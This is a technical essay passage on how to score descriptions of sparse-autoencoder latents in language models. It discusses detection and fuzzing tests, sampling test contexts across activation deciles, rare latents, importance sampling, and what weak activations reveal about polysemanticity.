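
Fuzzing's lead is plausible, since the top rating required the description to account for the active tokens, but it is uncertain with only 81 descriptions. If fuzzing and detection correlated with each other at 0.73 in this sample too, and were equally good at predicting human ratings, a gap of 0.10 or more would appear by chance about one time in ten.

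The raters' task also differed from the judge's. They graded how well a description fitted, while the judge sorted contexts into right and wrong. Paulo and Belrose note this difference when comparing the study with a later test in which people and models did the same task. The participants saw five contexts with marked tokens and had to find the one that did not activate the latent. Across 56 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with that of the people, who were Paulo and Belrose themselves. The test included no descriptions, so the result supports the idea that models read marked contexts much as people do, but it does not show that they apply descriptions in the same way.

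### Reading the two scores together

Paulo and colleagues recommend running both detection and fuzzing to find out whether a judge classifies examples for the right reason. As a rough guide based on the quartiles of their Gemma scores, a score above about 0.85 is high for either test, and one below about 0.65 is low. A gap of less than 0.1 between the two scores is hard to interpret with 200 contexts per test.

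A correct description can score low on both detection and fuzzing. EleutherAI found a latent in the small model Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation with no apparent pattern, but makes the model more likely to write "her" or "she" next. A judge given a correct description of this effect might still do badly on both tests, because it would have to work out from the preceding text whether Pythia was about to write such a pronoun.

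The table assumes the default setting, with wrong marks in non-activating text.

| Detection | Fuzzing | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The description identifies the right passages and is compatible with the active tokens. It may not say which tokens in a passage are active, as with the URL latent. | Run fuzzing with wrong marks in activating contexts. |
| High | Low | The description fits the passages but names the wrong tokens, or the latent also fires on incidental tokens that a strict judge rejects. | Read the marked tokens in the contexts that the judge rejected. |
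| Low | High | The description names the right kind of token but leaves out the context that the latent needs, as with the linking verbs. | Compare the text around active tokens with the text around the same tokens where the latent is zero. |
| Low | Low | The description is wrong, the judge cannot apply it, or the latent has no simple pattern in its input. | Try a new description and a stronger judge, then test the latent's effect on the model's output. |

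## Drawing activating test examples from the whole activation range

Detection and fuzzing both need contexts where the latent is active. A common latent has thousands of them in a large corpus, and its activation can be many times stronger in some than in others. Judges usually recognise the contexts with strong activations more easily, so the score depends on which contexts the researcher puts in the test.

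### The procedure

The steps below follow Paulo and colleagues.

1. Run the language model and its SAE over a large corpus and record every non-zero activation and its position. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of the web dataset RedPajama-v2, in sequences of 256 tokens.
2. Divide the text into 32-token contexts. Without overlaps, 10 million tokens make 312,500 of them.
3. For each latent, collect the activating contexts and note the peak activation in each, which is the highest value on any of its tokens.
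4. Set some of these contexts aside for the explainer.
5. Rank the rest by peak activation and cut the ranking into deciles, ten groups of equal size.
6. Draw ten contexts at random from each group, then add 100 non-activating examples.

If 2,000 activating contexts remain after step 4, each decile holds 200 and the judge sees one in twenty of them. Delphi's documentation recommends recording activations over at least 10 million tokens.

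The beginning-of-sequence token needs separate treatment because language models often have extremely large activations there. These could fill decile 10 with contexts that have nothing in common except their position. Paulo and colleagues discarded these activations when describing the Gemma latents because they had learned that the SAEs were not trained on them.

Ranking contexts by their peak activation gives a different sample from ranking individual tokens. Suppose a latent fires on three tokens in each context, with independent strengths. A context's peak is below the median token activation only if all three strengths are, which happens one time in eight. Weak activations therefore appear in the test mostly alongside stronger ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead builds each example around one target token, with up to 32 tokens before it, and samples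 from quartiles of the non-zero activations. This selects more examples for their weak activations, but such an example may also contain a strong activation a few words earlier.

### Keeping the explainer's examples out of the test

An explainer can write a description that fits the 40 examples it was shown but few other contexts. Such a description can still score well if the judge sees those same examples. The test contexts must therefore be new to the explainer, and delphi divides each latent's contexts into a training set for the explainer and a testing set for the judge.

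Separating contexts may not be enough, because two contexts from the same document often share names, subject and phrasing. For example, a rare latent might have 60 activating contexts, 40 of them from one long article about a lawsuit. A random split would put parts of the article in both sets, and a description that names the lawsuit would score well even if the latent responds to court cases in general. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by using separate articles for explanation and evaluation, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. It also sets the quartile boundaries using only the explanation articles, so the test articles don't affect what counts as a strong activation.

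A latent's activating contexts should be split at random into an explainer set and a test set before any are selected by activation strength. Suppose a latent has 150 activating contexts and the researcher gives the 40 strongest to the explainer without splitting them first. The contexts left for the test include none from deciles 10 and 9 and only a third of decile 8. A second description, written from a random 40, would be tested on different contexts, so the two scores would not be comparable. If the researcher splits the contexts first and samples the explainer's examples only from the explainer set, both descriptions can be tested on the same contexts.

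### An invented example

The sensitivities below and the specificity of 0.95 are invented. The judge in this example recognises nearly all of a latent's strongest contexts but few of its weakest.

| Decile | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If all the activating test contexts come from decile 10, balanced accuracy is (0.95 + 0.95)/2 = 0.95. If they come equally from all ten deciles, the mean sensitivity is 0.60 and balanced accuracy is (0.60 + 0.95)/2 = 0.775. The description, the judge and the non-activating examples are the same in both tests.

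The drop of 0.175 understates the problem because balanced accuracy halves any change in sensitivity. A reader who sees a score of 0.95 would expect the judge to miss one activating context in twenty, but it misses two in five.

The choice of contexts can also change which description scores higher. Suppose a second, broader description has a sensitivity of 0.85 in every decile and a specificity of 0.90. Its balanced accuracy is 0.875 in both tests. The narrower description scores higher than this on decile 10 but 0.10 lower on the whole range.

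### What each way of sampling estimates

Top-activation sampling estimates sensitivity only on the strongest contexts, and their strength depends on the size of the corpus. The 20 strongest contexts are the top 1% if the latent has 2,000 activating contexts and the top 0.01% if it has 200,000, so running more text through the model can raise the score without any change to the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in 2026, still computes its detection scores from top-activating contexts and random negatives.

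Uniform random sampling from all activating contexts in the corpus estimates the probability that the judge will accept a randomly chosen one, which is 0.60 in the invented example. Quantile sampling with equal numbers from each decile estimates the same probability, because each decile contains a tenth of the contexts. The two methods differ in how much their estimates vary by chance.

With n activating contexts in the test, mean sensitivity s̄ and sensitivity sₖ in decile k, the variance of the estimate is

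random: s̄(1 − s̄)/n

quantile: (1/n) × the mean of sₖ(1 − sₖ) over the ten deciles

The quantile formula leaves out the variation that comes from drawing too many strong or too many weak contexts. For the invented example with n = 100, the standard error is 0.049 with random sampling and 0.042 with quantile sampling. Random sampling would need about 134 contexts to match the precision of quantile sampling. If sensitivity were the same in every decile, the two formulas would give the same result.

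This saving is modest, and a better reason to use quantile sampling is that it guarantees the test covers every part of the range. A random sample of 100 contexts will almost certainly include some from each decile, but a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of missing any given decile. Quantile sampling also shows directly where in the range a description stops working. For a single latent the estimates are rough, because a decile's sensitivity measured on ten contexts has a standard error of about 0.15. Averaging over the 500 or more latents that Paulo and colleagues used to compare methods reduces the error from drawing only ten contexts to less than 0.01.

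### Equal counts and equal widths

Deciles contain equal numbers of contexts. A researcher could instead divide the range from zero to the strongest activation into ten bins of equal width. Both methods cover the whole range, but they can give very different scores because a latent usually has far more weak activations than strong ones.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a latent has 10,000 activating contexts whose peak activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and that the strongest is about 10. If this range is split into ten equal-width bins, the lowest bin, from 0 to 1, holds 63% of the contexts. The next two hold 23% and 9%, and the remaining seven share 5%. The top bin holds only about one context, too few to draw ten from.

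Deciles divide the same contexts very differently. Decile 10 runs from 2.3 to the maximum, which is 77% of the range, so the other nine share the lowest 23%.

Equal-width bins therefore over-represent strong activations relative to their frequency. Seven of the ten bins lie entirely within decile 10. With the sensitivities from the invented example, averaging the ten bins equally gives a sensitivity of about 0.89 and a balanced accuracy of 0.92, much closer to the 0.95 of the top-only test than to 0.775. Readers can't interpret a paper's scores if the only description of the sampling is "ten bins across the activation range".

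Sampling by decile matches how often the contexts occur, but it over-represents weak activations relative to their size. In the exponential example, the weaker half of the contexts accounts for 15% of the summed peak activations. A latent's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction is proportional to its activation, so a researcher who cares about what the latent does inside the model could reasonably give strong contexts more weight. Weighting each context by its peak would raise the sensitivity in the example from 0.60 to about 0.81 and balanced accuracy to 0.88, still well below 0.95. The weighted score measures something different from the unweighted one.

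Equal-width bins are useful for plotting how sensitivity changes with activation strength. Overall sensitivity is the average across bins, weighted by each bin's share of the contexts. In the example, this weighting brings the result back to 0.60.

A judge can also predict each example's activation band. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into quantile bins by the latent's peak activation, with an extra bin for documents that don't activate it. An explainer writes a description from ten documents spread across the bins. The judge then assigns 50 documents to bins, and the score is the Spearman correlation between the assigned and true bins. Unlike ordinary detection and fuzzing, this score measures how well the judge can tell which texts activate the latent more strongly than others.

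However, the marking rule in that study could cause problems for weakly activating contexts, because it highlights only tokens whose activation exceeds 10% of the latent's maximum over the whole corpus. Under the exponential distribution above, 63% of activating contexts would have no highlighted token. The explainer would have to guess what the latent responds to in those contexts, and a judge that saw the same highlights could infer from their absence that a context came from a low bin. A threshold relative to each context's own peak would avoid both problems.

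### Latents that rarely fire

Describing a latent from 40 activating contexts and testing the description on 100 others requires 140 in total, and many latents have fewer. Paulo and colleagues counted how often the latents in two Gemma 2 9b SAEs fired over 10 million tokens and averaged the results over layers.

| Latents in the SAE | Corpus | Sequence length | Fired at most 200 times | Never fired |
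|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | not given | 5% |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | about 10% | not given |

Switching to a version of The Pile without copyrighted text, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, reduced the share of latents that never fired more than lengthening the sequences did. The switch also halved the share that fired at most 200 times. The smaller SAE had far fewer latents that rarely fired. Paulo and colleagues took this as a sign that the larger SAE had learned more latents specific to its training data.

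Even 200 firings may not be enough, because if a latent fires on three tokens in each context, 200 firings come from only about 67 contexts, less than half the number that the description and the test require.

The simplest remedy is to collect activations on more text. A latent with 20 activating contexts in 10 million tokens would need about 70 million tokens to reach 140 contexts. This takes more computation in the model under study but no extra calls to the judge. Choosing a corpus in which the latent is common takes less computation, but the deciles are then specific to that corpus. A context about contract law might be in decile 10 on general web text but in decile 5 on a collection of court judgments. The best corpus resembles the text on which the researcher intends to use the latent.

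If using more text is impractical, the researcher can use fewer bands. With 50 contexts left for the test, each quartile contains 12 or 13, while each decile contains only five. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* draws "up to" 50 activating contexts across its quartiles, which allows for latents with fewer. The standard error then varies between latents, so each score should be reported with the number of contexts.

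Many studies leave out rare latents. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) keeps only latents with at least 15 activating samples in 2 million tokens. It also requires that at least 90% of a latent's samples still activate it after they are shortened, because many latents stop firing without the earlier text. For SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents from the SAEBench collection, the two filters together removed 35% of latents on average. For SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection, they removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million.

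The study acknowledges that its filtering may favour simpler latents. The filtering also makes SAEs of different sizes harder to compare, because it kept 21% of the latents in an SAE with a million and 49% in one with 65,000. Their average scores may differ because of which latents were left, even if the two SAEs are equally easy to describe.

The corpus has a similar effect in smaller tests. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus, about 3% of the text that Paulo and colleagues used. Of 300 latents sampled from an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, 258 had at least one activating context in the Pile, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia. For the larger Apertus-8B, requiring ten activating contexts reduced the number of usable latents by 51%. The study's reporting checklist includes the name, size and domain of the corpus, the number of activating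 examples and how the researchers selected them. It should also include the share of latents they excluded.

Rarity also affects how to average over the latents that remain. A simple mean gives a latent that fires 200 times the same weight as one that fires 200,000 times. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports frequency-adjusted F1 scores alongside the ordinary ones because the firing frequencies of its latents span many orders of magnitude. Quantile sampling does not apply to that study's latents, which are binary, so their activations cannot be ranked by strength.

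### Importance sampling with reweighting

A test can oversample strong contexts and still give an unbiased estimate if the researcher weights the results to correct for it. Suppose half of 100 test contexts come from decile 10 and the other half are spread evenly over all ten deciles. Decile 10 then supplies 55 contexts and every other decile supplies five. In the invented example, the judge accepts an unweighted share of 0.775, well above the true sensitivity of 0.60. Giving each context from decile 10 a weight of 10/55 and each of the others a weight of two makes the total weight of every decile equal and brings the estimate back to 0.60.

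This is importance sampling. In general, to estimate the mean of a quantity h under a distribution p, a researcher can draw from another distribution q and multiply each value by p/q:

E_p[h(x)] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · h(x)]

The identity holds as long as q assigns nonzero probability to every x that contributes to the mean. A test on decile 10 alone fails this condition, so no weighting can correct it. Top-and-random simulation scoring includes random text, but the usual procedure omits the correction.

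*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) used importance sampling to test descriptions of neurons in image models. Earlier crowd-sourced studies had shown people only the images that activated a neuron most strongly. The new study aimed to estimate the Pearson correlation, over all images in a dataset, between a neuron's activation and whether the image contained the concept in the neuron's description. People had to judge whether each image contained the concept, and having three people label every image would have cost about $600 per description.

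Labelling a small random sample doesn't work well, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none, in which case the correlation can't be estimated.

The correlation is the mean of ā · c̄, where ā is the neuron's activation on an image and c̄ is the concept label, both standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate has the lowest variance when images are sampled in proportion to the absolute value of this product. The labels are unknown until someone looks at the images, so Oikarinen and colleagues substituted predictions from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image. They added a small constant so that every image could be selected, and reweighted the ratings afterwards.

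In simulations and in a small test with paid raters, this used a thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling to reach about the same error. A simpler version, which sampled images mainly in proportion to the square of ā and did not use SigLIP, was less efficient than the full method but still much better than uniform sampling.

The raters, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 13% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues combined their answers using Bayes' rule, with SigLIP's prediction as the starting probability, and estimated that this reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, the two methods lowered the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720. The study covered 1,000 neuron-description pairs, with 90 images per pair and two raters per image.

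The $108,000 is the hypothetical cost of collecting 150 times as many ratings. Sampling accounts for only the factor of 30. The test with paid raters covered just five neurons, chosen for their clear concepts, such as "lizard", so the saving could be smaller for neurons that are harder to describe.

The result does not carry over directly to SAE latents with a language model as judge. The factor of five depends on the errors of human raters, and the factor of 30 depends on estimating a correlation, to which the strongest activations contribute most. Oversampling strongly activating contexts is inefficient for estimating mean sensitivity across the deciles. In the example with 55 contexts from decile 10, the standard error after reweighting is 0.059, compared with 0.042 for ten contexts from each decile. Even the best allocation, with more contexts from the middle deciles where the judge is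 least predictable, would lower the standard error only to 0.041.

Importance sampling is more promising for simulation scores, which are correlations and take far more compute per context. A text-embedding model that takes little compute could be used in place of SigLIP to predict which contexts fit the description.

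## How top-activation sampling changes descriptions and scores

An explainer shown mostly a latent's strongest activations tends to write a narrow description. If the test contexts also come mostly from the strongest activations, the score won't show that the description is narrow.

| | Test on the strongest contexts | Test on the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| **Explainer sees the strongest contexts** | The narrow description scores high because it fits the contexts in the test. | The same description loses sensitivity on weaker contexts, so its score falls. |
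| **Explainer sees the whole range** | The broader description gains nothing from covering weaker contexts. | The broader description gains from covering weaker contexts, provided the explainer found a pattern in them. |

The description changes between rows, and only the test changes between columns. Moving from the top left cell to the bottom right changes both, and their effects can cancel, leaving the score almost unchanged even though the new description covers far more of the latent's activity.

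### Strong, random and evenly spread examples

Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing the examples shown to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70b. For more than 500 latents, they took examples from the strongest contexts, at random from all activating contexts, or in equal numbers from each quantile. They scored the resulting descriptions on their usual test, which covers all ten activation deciles. The table gives the median scores for each choice of examples, with the interquartile range in brackets.

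| Score | Strongest contexts | Random draw | Equal numbers per quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) |
| Detection | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) |
| Embedding | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) |

The differences between the medians are small compared with the variation among latents, as the middle half of the scores spans about 0.2 in every cell. Using only the strongest contexts lowers the medians about as much as showing the explainer ten examples instead of 40, which reduced them from 0.76 to 0.73 for fuzzing and from 0.74 to 0.71 for detection. Replacing the explainer with the much smaller Llama 8b lowered both medians more, to 0.70.

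With 500 latents and this much spread, the standard error of the difference between two medians is roughly 0.011 for fuzzing and 0.012 for detection, if we treat the groups as independent. The 0.04 fuzzing gap between top and quantile sampling is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.02 detection gap could be. Comparing the two descriptions of each latent directly would give more precise estimates of these gaps.

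Random and quantile sampling give nearly the same results, as one would expect with 40 examples. A random draw contains four examples from each decile on average and has a 1.5% chance of missing any particular decile.

The differences are larger within deciles than in the overall score. Paulo and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy fell towards the weaker deciles for every kind of description, but faster for those based on the strongest contexts. These descriptions also had higher specificity, because a narrow description fits fewer random passages. The overall score combines this gain with the loss of sensitivity. If, to use invented numbers, narrow descriptions raised specificity by 0.06 and lowered mean sensitivity by 0.12, balanced accuracy would fall by only 0.03. If the loss of sensitivity grew steadily from zero in decile 10, it would reach 0.24 in decile 1.

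Embedding scoring gives the highest scores to descriptions written from the strongest contexts. Their lead of 0.02 over quantile sampling could be chance, but their lead of 0.04 over random sampling probably isn't. This may be because embedding scoring has no cut-off. A judge given the description "stop after don't" has to answer yes or no for a passage containing "won't stop", and a strict judge answers no. Under embedding scoring, the passage only has to be more similar to the description than unrelated passages are. If this is right, some of the penalty for narrow descriptions comes from the yes-or-no format, and using the judge's token probabilities as graded answers would reduce it.

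### The same descriptions on two kinds of test

Paulo and colleagues infer from the accuracy by decile that a test on the most activating examples alone would not reveal the weakness of narrow descriptions. The inference is sound because the sensitivity in such a test is roughly the sensitivity in decile 10, where narrow descriptions do best. Narrow descriptions also have higher specificity, so they might even score higher than broad ones.

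No published study seems to have scored one set of SAE latent descriptions on both kinds of test. The closest is *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, in which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) studied neurons in image and language models. They started with the correct concept for each neuron, recorded as a label of 1 or 0 on every input, and then corrupted the labels in two ways. In the missing labels test, they removed half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, which imitates a description that is too general. A reliable score should fall in both tests, so they counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

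On uniformly sampled inputs, the correlation between activations and labels fell for 99.4% of neurons when labels were missing and for 99.9% when there were extra labels, so it passed both tests. With top-and-random sampling, which used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random inputs, the correlation fell for 87.8% of neurons when labels were missing and 60.3% when there were extra labels.

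The second drop occurs because a small random sample rarely includes any of the extra labels. If a concept applies to one input in 1,000, the extra labels fall on about one more input in 1,000. A random sample of 25 inputs has only a 2.5% chance of containing an input with an extra label, so the score usually stays the same.

Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and measured how well the scores ranked correct pairings above incorrect ones. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for guessing. When they used correlation as the score, the area was 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

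The choice of test inputs can thus change which descriptions look best. But in this study, the error that top-and-random sampling hid most often was excessive breadth, whereas the main concern with top-activation sampling is that descriptions will be too narrow. The missing labels test removes labels at random, including from the strongest inputs, so even a test on those inputs alone detects the change. By contrast, a description from an explainer given only strongly activating contexts fails mostly on weakly activating ones. Removing labels only from inputs with weak activations would imitate this error more closely.

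Older neuron descriptions also did worse under a broader test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each GPT-2 XL neuron activated on all texts that referred to the concept in GPT-4's description, and only on those. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that descriptions with very high top-and-random correlations had relatively low F1 scores on this test, and they attribute this to the sampling. The two tests also differed in other ways, so sampling may explain only part of the gap.

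Some tests exclude weaker activations but don't limit themselves to the strongest. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses up to 64 activating contexts per latent, all from above the median activation. With the hypothetical sensitivities from the previous section, such a test would give a balanced accuracy of 0.885, compared with 0.775 for a test that samples the whole range.

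### The "buffer" latent and the food latent

Two latents in Gemma 2 9b show how much the explainer's examples can matter in individual cases. Paulo and colleagues wrote two descriptions of each latent, one from the contexts that activated it most strongly and one from contexts across its whole activation range.

| Latent | Explainer's examples | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Strongest contexts | 0.80 | 0.74 |
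| Buffer | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest contexts | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The explainer's description from the first latent's strongest contexts was the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, with physical barriers, chemical reactions and data processing as examples. The description from contexts across the whole activation range covers words for separation in space or time, such as buffers, zones and cushions. It also includes "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", which refer to enthusiasts and a television show.

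The detection scores imply a large difference in sensitivity. Specificity cannot exceed 1, so sensitivity is at least 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. This lower bound is 0.48 for the narrow description and 0.86 for the broad one. Random text rarely mentions buffers, so the narrow description's specificity is probably close to 1 and its sensitivity is probably not far above 0.48. If so, the judge rejected about half of the activating contexts.

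Even the broad description may not be the best one. Its examples suggest that the latent responds to the letters "buff" regardless of meaning. The description "words beginning with 'buff'" would be shorter and might score just as high.

The food latent shows the opposite result. When the explainer saw only the strongest contexts, it described food and events involving food, often with leftovers. When it saw contexts from the whole activation range, it wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. This second description fits almost any English sentence and scores barely above random descriptions.

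The explainer missed a food pattern that was present in the contexts. The food description scored 0.89 on a test that covered every decile, so its sensitivity was at least 0.78. In a random draw of 40 activating contexts, about 31 or more should therefore have been recognisable from that description, so the scores don't support blaming the miss on weak contexts being unrelated to food.

The likely reason is that the two latents' contexts have different things in common. The buffer latent's active tokens look alike but vary in meaning, so each weaker context gives the explainer another "buff" word between delimiters that it can add to the description. The food latent's contexts probably share a subject, while its active tokens vary. If many weaker contexts mark words such as "of" or "some", an explainer that concentrates on marked words will describe grammar. The strongest contexts make the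 subject harder to overlook.

The prompt may add to the difficulty, since Paulo and colleagues instruct the explainer not to list possible interpretations. If the explainer can't find one specific pattern in 40 varied contexts, it is likely to give a vague description that covers them all. A prompt that allowed descriptions such as "mostly food, otherwise unclear" might avoid this.

A researcher can write one description from a latent's strongest contexts and another from its whole range of activations, then keep the one that scores higher on the whole range. For these two latents, this would give a mean detection score of 0.91, compared with 0.815 using only the strongest contexts and 0.735 using only the whole range. The gain would usually be much smaller, because Paulo and colleagues chose these latents to illustrate opposite failures. Testing two descriptions also doubles the amount of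 scoring. The higher of the two scores is slightly too high on average, because chance partly determines which description is chosen, so that description needs a final test on new contexts.

### Mixing strong and weak examples

Several recent studies give the explainer a mixture of the strongest contexts and others. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses the five strongest and five chosen at random from the rest. It reports that the strongest contexts are often very similar to one another, which leads the explainer to describe their literal wording. Descriptions based on top activations may therefore be narrow partly because the examples are repetitive. Removing near-duplicates before choosing the strongest contexts would reduce this repetition but would not add weaker contexts.

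*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of the non-zero activations. In a full set of 30, at least half therefore come from the top quartile, but ten come from below the median. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the protocol of the benchmark SAEBench, which combines the strongest activations with importance-weighted samples from the rest. This requires a latent to fire outside its strongest examples, and the study discards latents that don't.

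Mixtures might have helped with both latents above, since the strongest contexts show the food pattern clearly and the weaker ones include "Buffy". But Paulo and colleagues did not include a mixture in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether one would beat quantile sampling on average.

The explainer may also do better if it knows which examples activate the latent strongly. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* groups the snippets in the explainer's prompt by activation quantile. The explainer can then look for a pattern in the strongest group and check how far it continues into the weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues' prompt gives similar information by including activation strengths, but the explainer has to sort the examples itself.

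### High precision and low recall in a multilingual study

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) generated descriptions from top-activating examples and tested them on examples from the whole activation range. They searched the SAEs of Llama 3.2 1B for latents that respond mainly to one of 15 languages. A latent qualified if it fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language, and if the share of tokens it fired on in every other language was less than half as large. They found 540 such latents among about two million.

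GPT-4.1 described each latent from its 40 strongest contexts. The test used 50 activating contexts spread over the deciles and 50 non-activating ones. Median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, about the same as for the Gemma latents. Averaged over languages and both tests, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.64. Since the two groups were the same size, these averages imply that the judge missed 36% of the activating contexts and wrongly accepted about 11% of the non-activating ones.

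Andrylie and colleagues attribute the low recall to the examples given to the explainer. They argue that a description based on the strongest contexts can reflect one or a few languages and leave out weaker activations in others. The result agrees with Paulo and colleagues' findings, but it is weak evidence that the examples caused the low recall, because Andrylie and colleagues did not compare these descriptions with a second set based on the whole activation range. In the Gemma experiment, sensitivity fell on weak contexts for every sampling method, so much of the shortfall in recall might have remained with quantile sampling.

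The high precision may also be partly due to easy non-activating examples. Each latent fires in nearly every example of its own language, so most text where it does not fire must be in another language. A judge given a description of Spanish verb endings can reject Korean text without knowing much about the latent.

### The case for favouring strong activations

Some researchers would reply that a description should concentrate on a latent's strongest activations because they matter most. An apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined supports this view. Most of its activations, especially the stronger ones, are on apostrophes, while some of the weaker ones are on similar tokens such as other punctuation. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution from the model's activations, the prediction of "s", which often follows an apostrophe, fell most. "Apostrophes" is a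 good short description of this latent. "Punctuation, especially apostrophes" would cover more of its activations but would also fit almost every passage of English.

Strongly activating contexts can also make the explainer's task easier. Atkinson and Feucht report that the OpenAI team behind simulation scoring got better results when it showed the explainer highly activating examples instead of random ones. Neurons are rarely active, so random text contains little to describe. Sampling randomly from activating contexts is a better alternative, and in the Gemma experiment it did slightly better than the strongest contexts on detection and fuzzing. Although the average difference was small, some latents, such as the food latent, had large losses.

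Descriptions written from the strongest contexts are also usually more concise. Paulo and colleagues consider shorter descriptions generally more useful, but their scores don't account for length. An explainer can therefore raise its score by adding a clause for each kind of weak context, even if that makes the description tedious to read.

Strong activations are also a reasonable guide for steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the model's activations to change its output. Andrylie and colleagues added between 0.1 and 0.5 times a latent's largest recorded activation at every token. If most of the latent's ordinary activations are far below that maximum, even the lower part of this range is strong by comparison. Still, the best description for steering would be of the latent's effect on the output, which neither detection nor fuzzing measures.

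The argument is much weaker when people use a description to interpret any activation they come across. Suppose a researcher sees the buffer latent fire on a new passage and looks up the narrow description. The researcher has no reason to expect an activation from decile 10, so if the passage comes from text similar to the test contexts, the probability that the description fits is roughly its sensitivity over the whole range, about one half.

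Some uses of latents ignore activation strength. Andrylie and colleagues built a language classifier that counts how often each language's latents are non-zero across all tokens and layers, then picks the language with the highest count. On Llama 3.2 1B, it performed slightly worse than fastText, a standard text classifier. A barely active latent adds as much to the count as a strongly active one, so half of a typical latent's count comes from activations below its median.

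The researchers use the descriptions to explain the classifier's decisions, but descriptions based on the strongest examples can mislead. One of their Japanese latents is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words, and they warn that in such cases these descriptions may be biased towards other languages. Someone who wanted to know why the classifier had labelled a text as Japanese could then find a description of Bulgarian.

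Even if weak activations were mostly noise, readers would need to know that the description does not apply to them. A researcher who prefers to describe only strong activations can publish a minimum activation strength with each description, test the description on contexts above that minimum, and report what share of the latent's activating contexts fall below it.

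## What weaker activations reveal about polysemantic latents

A judge usually accepts fewer activating contexts in the lower deciles than in the higher ones. This may be because the latent is polysemantic, meaning it responds to two or more unrelated kinds of text. But there are other causes, and a detection score can't separate them, because the judge's answer shows only that a context doesn't fit the description, not what the context contains.

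### Four causes of low accuracy in the lower deciles

A latent may have a second meaning that appears mainly among its weaker activations. For example, a latent might fire strongly on text about chess and weakly on text about tax law. The description "chess" would fit the strong contexts but not many of the weak ones.

Alternatively, the latent may have one meaning and activate more weakly on milder examples of it. A latent for anger might activate strongly on "furious" and weakly on "a little annoyed". A judge given the description "expressions of rage" would accept the first and probably reject the second, although both express some degree of anger.

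Some weak activations may be noise. The latents' directions overlap, so a vector that represents one concept also has small components along other latents' directions. If one of these components is large enough, the corresponding latent fires on text unrelated to its meaning.

Finally, the description may be too narrow for a latent that has the same meaning at every activation strength. The first description of the buffer latent left out "buffs" and "Buffy", so it was too narrow if the latent's meaning is the letters "buff". A researcher who counts the senses of words would call it polysemantic. Zhang and Wang (2026) acknowledge in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that evidence about whether a latent has one meaning depends on how finely the researcher divides concepts.

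| Cause | What the missed contexts have in common | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Second meaning | A pattern unrelated to the description | Describe the second meaning separately |
| Fading meaning | A weaker form of the described pattern | Describe the whole scale |
| Noise | Nothing | Publish a minimum activation strength with the description |
| Narrow description | Close variants of the described pattern | Broaden the description |

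### Two latents with the same sensitivity

The numbers in this example are invented. Meaning A accounts for every context in deciles 10 and 9 of a latent, and for half of the contexts in each of the other eight deciles. The other half have an unrelated meaning, B. A judge that makes no mistakes and has a perfect description of A accepts every A context and rejects every B context, so its sensitivity is

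(2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.60

A second latent has a single meaning that fades, with the same sensitivities as in the earlier example of sampling by decile.

| Decile | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
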